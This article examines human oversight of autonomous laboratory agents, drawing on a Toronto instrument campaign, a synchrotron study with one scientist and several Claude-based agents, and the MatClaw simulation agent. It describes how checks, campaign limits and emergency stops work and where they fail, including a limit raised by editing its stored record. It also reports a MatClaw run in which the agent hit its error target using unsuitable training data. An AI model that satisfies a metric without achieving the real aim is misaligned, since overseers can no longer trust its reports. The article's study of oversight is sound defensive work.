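| Search limits | Which elements, methods and amounts the agent may use, and how many tests | The search drifts towards candidates nobody wants |
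| First use of an instrument | Whether the method works and the instrument is free | The agent wastes samples or disrupts someone else's experiment |
| Unusual result | Whether to repeat it, investigate, discard it or stop | One error steers the rounds that follow |
| Synthesis of a hazardous candidate | Whether to make it, how much, and with what protection | Someone gets hurt |
| Final claim | Whether the evidence supports the wording | "New" turns out to mean new to one program, as with A-Lab |

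The harm a mistake can do varies widely between these points. A poor candidate in a computational search wastes a few seconds, while a bad furnace recipe can ruin equipment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a community roadmap by Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), argues that an agent's authority should match the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and should expand only as evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates. Under this rule, an agent could choose simulations freely but still need a chemist's approval before a robot heats an unfamiliar compound.

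### Three ways to divide the work

A person can approve every step, approve a bounded campaign once, or let the agent work and review only the exceptions.

| Arrangement | Workload | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Grows with the number of actions | A fault that shows only across many steps, or one that a hurried reviewer waves through |
| Approval of a bounded campaign | One long review at the start | A bad choice that stays inside the limits |
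| Review by exception | Grows with the number of alerts | Any fault that triggers no alert |

Approving every step is practical when each step is slow. A chemist can easily check six films before a day of laboratory work. But if a chemist spent one minute approving each of *ChemNavigator*'s 200 molecules, its 27-minute campaign would take nearly four hours, and one minute is hardly enough to judge a molecule.

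Many requests also aren't worth a person's attention. In an X-ray experiment described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), the agent that ran the instrument asked for permission even to change a sample's name slightly. A scientist who receives many trivial requests may start approving every request without reading it, including the important ones.

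Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of agents in commercial use, most of which ran only a handful of steps before a person intervened. A closed-loop campaign needs far more steps, so its designers have to decide in advance which ones can run without human intervention.

### A bounded campaign in Toronto

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested the bounded arrangement on a real instrument at the University of Toronto. The campaign concerned a reaction that makes an organic dye, not a search for new materials, but the problem of controlling the agent is much the same because it had to share the instrument and could use up samples.

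The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine into the dye 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene using an oxidant, a chemical that removes electrons. The agent proposed six oxidant systems, each in four amounts, plus four control samples. Experimental chemists reviewed the design and prepared all 28 samples by hand in separate wells of a plastic plate. The agent's job was to choose the order of measurement, interpret the results and rank the conditions. The instrument separates each mixture into its components and measures their molecular mass and the light they absorb.

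Two permissions came from the researcher. One was approval of the campaign's limits, which the agent had drafted:

- the objective and the score
- the measurement method
- the volume of each injection into the instrument
- the maximum number of injections
- the wells the agent could use

The other was a switch that allowed the agent to use the instrument at all. With both in place, the agent could submit a sample, read the result and choose the next one without asking permission again.

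The agent could reach the instrument only by sending requests, and ordinary code checked each one. The agent's own software checked the switch, the emergency stop and the campaign limits. A database service then confirmed that the sample existed. Finally, the computer beside the instrument checked that nobody else was using the instrument, that the method was on an approved list and that the queue had room.

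The researcher could turn the switch off at any time, cancel the agent's current turn, or press an emergency stop. The emergency stop blocks further submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent until a person releases the stop, but it does not interrupt an injection already running. Nobody used the emergency stop or the cancel button during the campaign, so the study doesn't show how well they work in practice.

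### Twelve refusals and a quiet night's work

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign. Code refused or postponed 12 of its requests.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet turned on the switch | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
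| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

The agent responded sensibly to the refusals. When its attempt to submit an injection with the switch off was refused, for example, it posted the request for the researcher to review. But this was the only refusal that enforced the need for a person's permission, and most of the others prevented duplicates and collisions. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or went over its budget, so the checks on those limits never stopped it.

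All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. This shows that the loop could keep running within its limits for about the length of a night, though the researcher could have watched the display during that time without writing anything.

The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures, and the researcher asked it to measure them again. The instrument was busy when the agent resubmitted one, and the log contains no further injection of the other.

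Potassium permanganate gave by far the most dye, and it worked best at the highest amount tested, four molecules of permanganate per molecule of p-toluidine. The best wells for the next three oxidants gave signals only 7% to 8% as strong. Each measurement had an uncertainty of about 13%, so Liu and colleagues sensibly declined to rank those three.

Three organic chemists independently reviewed the evidence that the product was the intended dye, and the researchers made a reference sample that gave the same signals. The researchers also reintegrated the peaks in the instrument maker's software, which confirmed that permanganate performed best. Each condition had only one well, so the variation in yield between repeated reactions is unknown.

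### How the limit went from 20 to 30

The researcher approved up to 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the campaign record without going through the approval step.

The researcher wanted the change, so the agent did not escape its limit. But the limit was only as secure as the record that stored it. Any person or program able to edit that record can make later checks enforce the wrong number. An amendment should go through the same approval as the original limit, and the record should keep the old value, the new value, the reason and the name of the person who approved the change.

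The limit also applied only to the campaign, which used exactly 20 injections. Another 12 took place outside it. One was a solvent test, and eleven were single injections that the agent submitted before the researcher approved the campaign. The switch alone permits single injections. The extra injections made no difference to the dye study, but if the sample were scarce or each test were dangerous, the limit should cover every use of the instrument.

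Liu and colleagues also did not test an intervention trigger, a condition defined in advance that pauses the campaign and calls a person, who decides whether to resume or end it. One such condition could be a control sample that unexpectedly contains dye. The study therefore supports having a person approve a bounded campaign but provides little evidence about review by exception.

### The replay used stored measurements

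Because the researcher had asked for every well to be measured, the live campaign could not show whether the agent was good at choosing wells. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the stored data. A simulated instrument returned the existing measurement for a well only after the agent had selected it. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 23 simulated campaigns, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections.

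With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best condition. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. Measuring the wells in random order would reach it at injection (28 + 1)/2 = 14.5 on average.

Random order is a weak baseline here, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The best well held the highest amount of its oxidant, so a fixed rule to test each oxidant at its highest amount first would have found it within six injections. That rule is easy to pick with hindsight, but a chemist might well have started with it anyway.

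The replay also suggests that a supervisor's limits affect how an agent searches. In the one campaign with a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at its 21st injection. A larger budget may therefore make the search more thorough but slower to find the best candidate. Whoever approves the budget should say whether they want a thorough search or a faster one.

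### Reviewing hazards before synthesis

The Toronto checks controlled which requests reached the instrument but did not assess whether an experiment was chemically dangerous. Chemists had reviewed the design and prepared the plate, and each reaction well contained only 0.1 millilitres of a 20-millimolar solution, or about 0.2 milligrams of p-toluidine. An agent that also controlled synthesis would need a separate hazard review.

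A list of permitted chemicals is not enough for that review, because chemicals that are safe to handle alone can be dangerous together. Sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach and one of the Toronto oxidants, releases chlorine gas when mixed with an acid. Scale also matters, because a larger batch has less surface area for its volume and loses heat more slowly, so a reaction that is harmless in a well can run out of control in a flask.

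The reviewer needs the full recipe, including the order of mixing, the amounts, the highest temperature and the likely by-products. An approval should cover a stated range of recipes, and any recipe outside that range should go back to a person. The review has to happen before anyone loads the starting materials, because an emergency stop can prevent the next command but cannot separate chemicals that have already mixed.

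Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent, El Agente Seguro, to assess hazards before a person approves the campaign. It is still a proposal, and the Toronto campaign provides no evidence of how many hazards it would catch. The agent could help a chemist find known incompatibilities, but a candidate that nobody has made may have hazards that no database lists.

Remote laboratories make screening more pressing. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another, and they describe screening between the digital design and the physical experiment as largely voluntary. They also report a proposal for commercial laboratories to verify their customers' identities, much as gene-synthesis companies already regulate themselves. Identity checks address deliberate misuse, but preventing an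 accident with a legitimate customer's recipe would still require a chemical review.

### One scientist and a team of agents

The Toronto researcher approved a plan and then mostly let the agent work on its own. Supervision was much closer in the X-ray study, which, unlike the Toronto work, was on materials. Luthra and colleagues used a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays, at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map films in which nanoparticles pack together in regular patterns. The best-studied sample contained tiny rods that lay flat in some places and stood upright in others.

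One scientist directed a lead agent and several specialist agents, all built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One specialist ran the instrument, one analysed the X-ray patterns, one managed the Gaussian process that chose the next position, and one produced plots and reports. The team worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions.

The scientist set the goal of the search and changed it as results came in. The team first searched for the places where upright rods gave the strongest signal, then for the boundary of a distinctive region, and finally mapped how the direction of the rods varied. The scientist also requested changes to the search area, the noise model and the acquisition rule. The agents wrote and edited the code for these changes, ran the measurements and made many of the smaller decisions.

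Models then went through the saved messages and labelled who had proposed, decided and corrected each thing.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the scientist | 253 of 1,362 | 299 of 1,881 | 268 of 1,551 |
| Decisions made by the scientist | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Decisions made by the lead agent | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Corrected errors that the scientist caught | 17 of 87 | 14 of 162 | 26 of 143 |
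| Corrected errors that the scientist introduced | 5 | 9 | 7 |

The scientist sent 820 messages, or about one every four minutes. The agents had taken over most of the programming, but the experiment still needed a person's nearly constant attention. With the agents' help, that person could do work that had usually required three experts. Luthra and colleagues estimate that setting up a basic autonomous experiment at this instrument used to take about six hours and took about two in their sessions.

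When one participant decided on another's idea, the scientist made 51% to 55% of the decisions. Shares of decisions understate the scientist's influence, because a change of objective counts the same as a minor technical choice. The scientist's own ideas also led to code changes more often than the agents' ideas did.

### What the scientist noticed

The scientist caught 57 of the 392 corrected errors, or about 15%. Many of these were visible in the plots but hard to detect from the code. For example, the smallest allowed step between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist saw on the map that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and the Gaussian-process agent then found and fixed the fault. The scientist also noticed that the analysis had assigned directions to rods at places where the X-ray pattern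 had no valid peak.

The scientist also made mistakes, such as giving the agents the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors. A supervisor's instructions deserve the same checks as an agent's proposals, especially when the agent would otherwise treat them as certain.

These counts include only errors that the scientist or an agent caught, so nobody can calculate from them what share of all errors the team found. The labels are also approximate. When a person checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events, 62% to 86% were correct in every detail, depending on the type of chain. The counts come from one scientist at one instrument and may not be typical.

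The logs are more useful for tracing contributions than for assigning responsibility. About half of the decisions drew on another participant's idea or evidence, and 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. For the measurement grid, a reader can find who confirmed the setting, who noticed the problem and who fixed it. But whether the scientist should have checked sooner depends on duties that the laboratory has to set. An agent cannot take responsibility for a published claim, so a person has to take it, even when agents made most of the decisions behind the claim.

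### When the agent needed an expert

Supervisors need specialist knowledge to notice some errors. *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) describes an agent that writes and runs its own simulation code. Zhang and Yakobson tested it on CuInP₂S₆, a ferroelectric, which is a material whose electric polarisation can be reversed by a field. The polarisation reverses when copper atoms cross from one side of a layer to the other.

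The agent had to train an MLIP to imitate a published one. It could choose the temperatures and the length of the simulations that supplied the training data, and it could stop once the new MLIP's average force error on separate test data fell below 0.10 eV per ångström.

On the first attempt, the agent fixed its own programming errors, finished in 44 minutes and reported an error of 0.082. But it had simulated only one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) at each temperature, and a copper atom typically takes at least ten picoseconds to cross. No atom crossed in the training data, and the test could not reveal this omission because its data came from an even shorter simulation. The agent had met its target with a potential that was unreliable for these crossings, the process that matters in this material.

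For the second attempt, Zhang and Yakobson gave the agent a paper describing how other researchers had trained a potential for CuInP₂S₆. They added one instruction, to simulate at least 20 picoseconds at each temperature. Copper atoms now crossed often. The harder test data raised the error to 0.103, which was above the target, so the agent collected more data. After two more rounds of training, the error was 0.098.

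The second potential had a higher error than the first but was trained on the right kind of data. A supervisor who compared only the two errors would have picked the wrong potential. Testing both potentials on the second set of data would measure the improvement directly.

The paper and the instruction probably helped in different ways. The instruction guaranteed longer simulations, which produced the crossings. The paper supplied a rule for choosing new training structures, which was to keep those for which several models' predictions differ moderately and discard those for which they differ so much that the structure is probably unphysical. At 1,000 kelvin, only 26 of 501 structures passed. Because both changes came at once, the experiment cannot show how much the paper alone would have helped. The agent also departed from the paper by training two models, although its notes recorded that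 the paper used four.

A second task shows that an expert may need to add little. The agent had to find the temperature at which a single layer of the material loses its polarisation. It first reported 230 ± 35 kelvin, although its measure of polarisation was higher at 350 kelvin than at 300, which makes no physical sense. Zhang and Yakobson then required a trial simulation to confirm that the measure had settled before the main calculations. With this check, the agent reported 261 ± 10 kelvin in 8 steps instead of 17.

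A smaller uncertainty does not prove that an answer is right, and the agent's result for a single layer differed from the known value for the bulk material, about 315 kelvin. A comment from Rahul Rao prompted Zhang and Yakobson to explain the difference, and they had the agent repeat the calculation for the bulk. It obtained 343 ± 5 kelvin, close to the roughly 340 kelvin that the developers of the original potential had reported. This supports the explanation that a single layer behaves differently from the bulk.

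### Does a human in the loop ensure safety or correctness?

These cases suggest that how well human oversight works depends on what the supervisor can see, what they know and how much time they have, although people often cite it as a guarantee.

In the X-ray study, a scientist who sent a message every four minutes caught only a minority of the errors that were corrected. In the first MatClaw run, every step finished and the score passed, so a supervisor who knew programming but not ferroelectrics would have had no reason to object. Expertise may not be enough either, since unassisted specialists in *DeepFact* misjudged many of the claims they checked.

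Supervisors also have limited time. Queen and colleagues' unassisted reviewers had an hour each and found almost none of the planted errors, so a supervisor with one minute per decision is unlikely to do better on equally subtle errors. A-Lab's developers had far longer and still published claims of new materials that they later had to correct.

People can also depend too much on the agent they supervise. If the agent selects the plots and writes the summary, its mistakes affect what the supervisor sees. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend checking any high-consequence action against independent measurements that the agent does not control. On a furnace, for example, a separate temperature sensor could cut the power automatically.

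None of these studies measured whether human oversight prevents accidents, and the Toronto campaign ended without anyone needing the emergency stop. The claim that a human in the loop ensures safety is therefore unproven. The studies' evidence is mostly about correctness, and the stronger claim that a human in the loop ensures correctness is false.

### The case for bounded delegation

Defenders of delegation reply that people have limited attention and should focus it on the decisions that need it. Suppose a campaign has 200 actions, ten of which contain a serious fault, and a reviewer has 200 minutes. The reviewer could spend one minute on each action. Alternatively, code could flag 20 actions, including eight of the ten faulty ones, and the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each flagged action.

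If the reviewer recognises 30% of faults in one minute and 80% in ten, the results are:

- review of every action: 10 × 0.30 = 3 faults found
- review of flagged actions: 8 × 0.80 = 6.4 faults found

With delegation, the reviewer finds more than twice as many faults for the same effort. But if the 20 flagged actions include only three of the faults, the reviewer finds 2.4 and would find more by looking at everything. At these invented rates, the flagged actions must include at least 38% of the faults for delegation to be worthwhile.

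The argument therefore depends on the alerts, and MatClaw shows why good ones are hard to write. The agent's programming errors produced error messages, which it handled by itself, but its scientific errors produced none. An alert for scientific errors would have to test the science directly, for example by checking that copper atoms had crossed or that the polarisation fell with temperature. Code can easily do both checks once an expert has thought of them.

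This is also the best argument for using expert time at the start. One sentence about simulation length improved every simulation that followed, whereas an expert approving each job would have had to apply the same knowledge each time. But Zhang and Yakobson wrote that sentence only after seeing the first attempt fail. Other teams could learn what limits to set by running a short trial campaign, which an expert reviews in detail before approving the long one.

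Teams can also rehearse the exceptions without risking a sample. Liu and colleagues have a simulated instrument that returns stored files, and it could just as easily return files showing a blank run, a contaminated control or a sudden loss of signal. A rehearsal would show whether the campaign pauses, how long a person takes to respond, and whether that person has enough information to decide.
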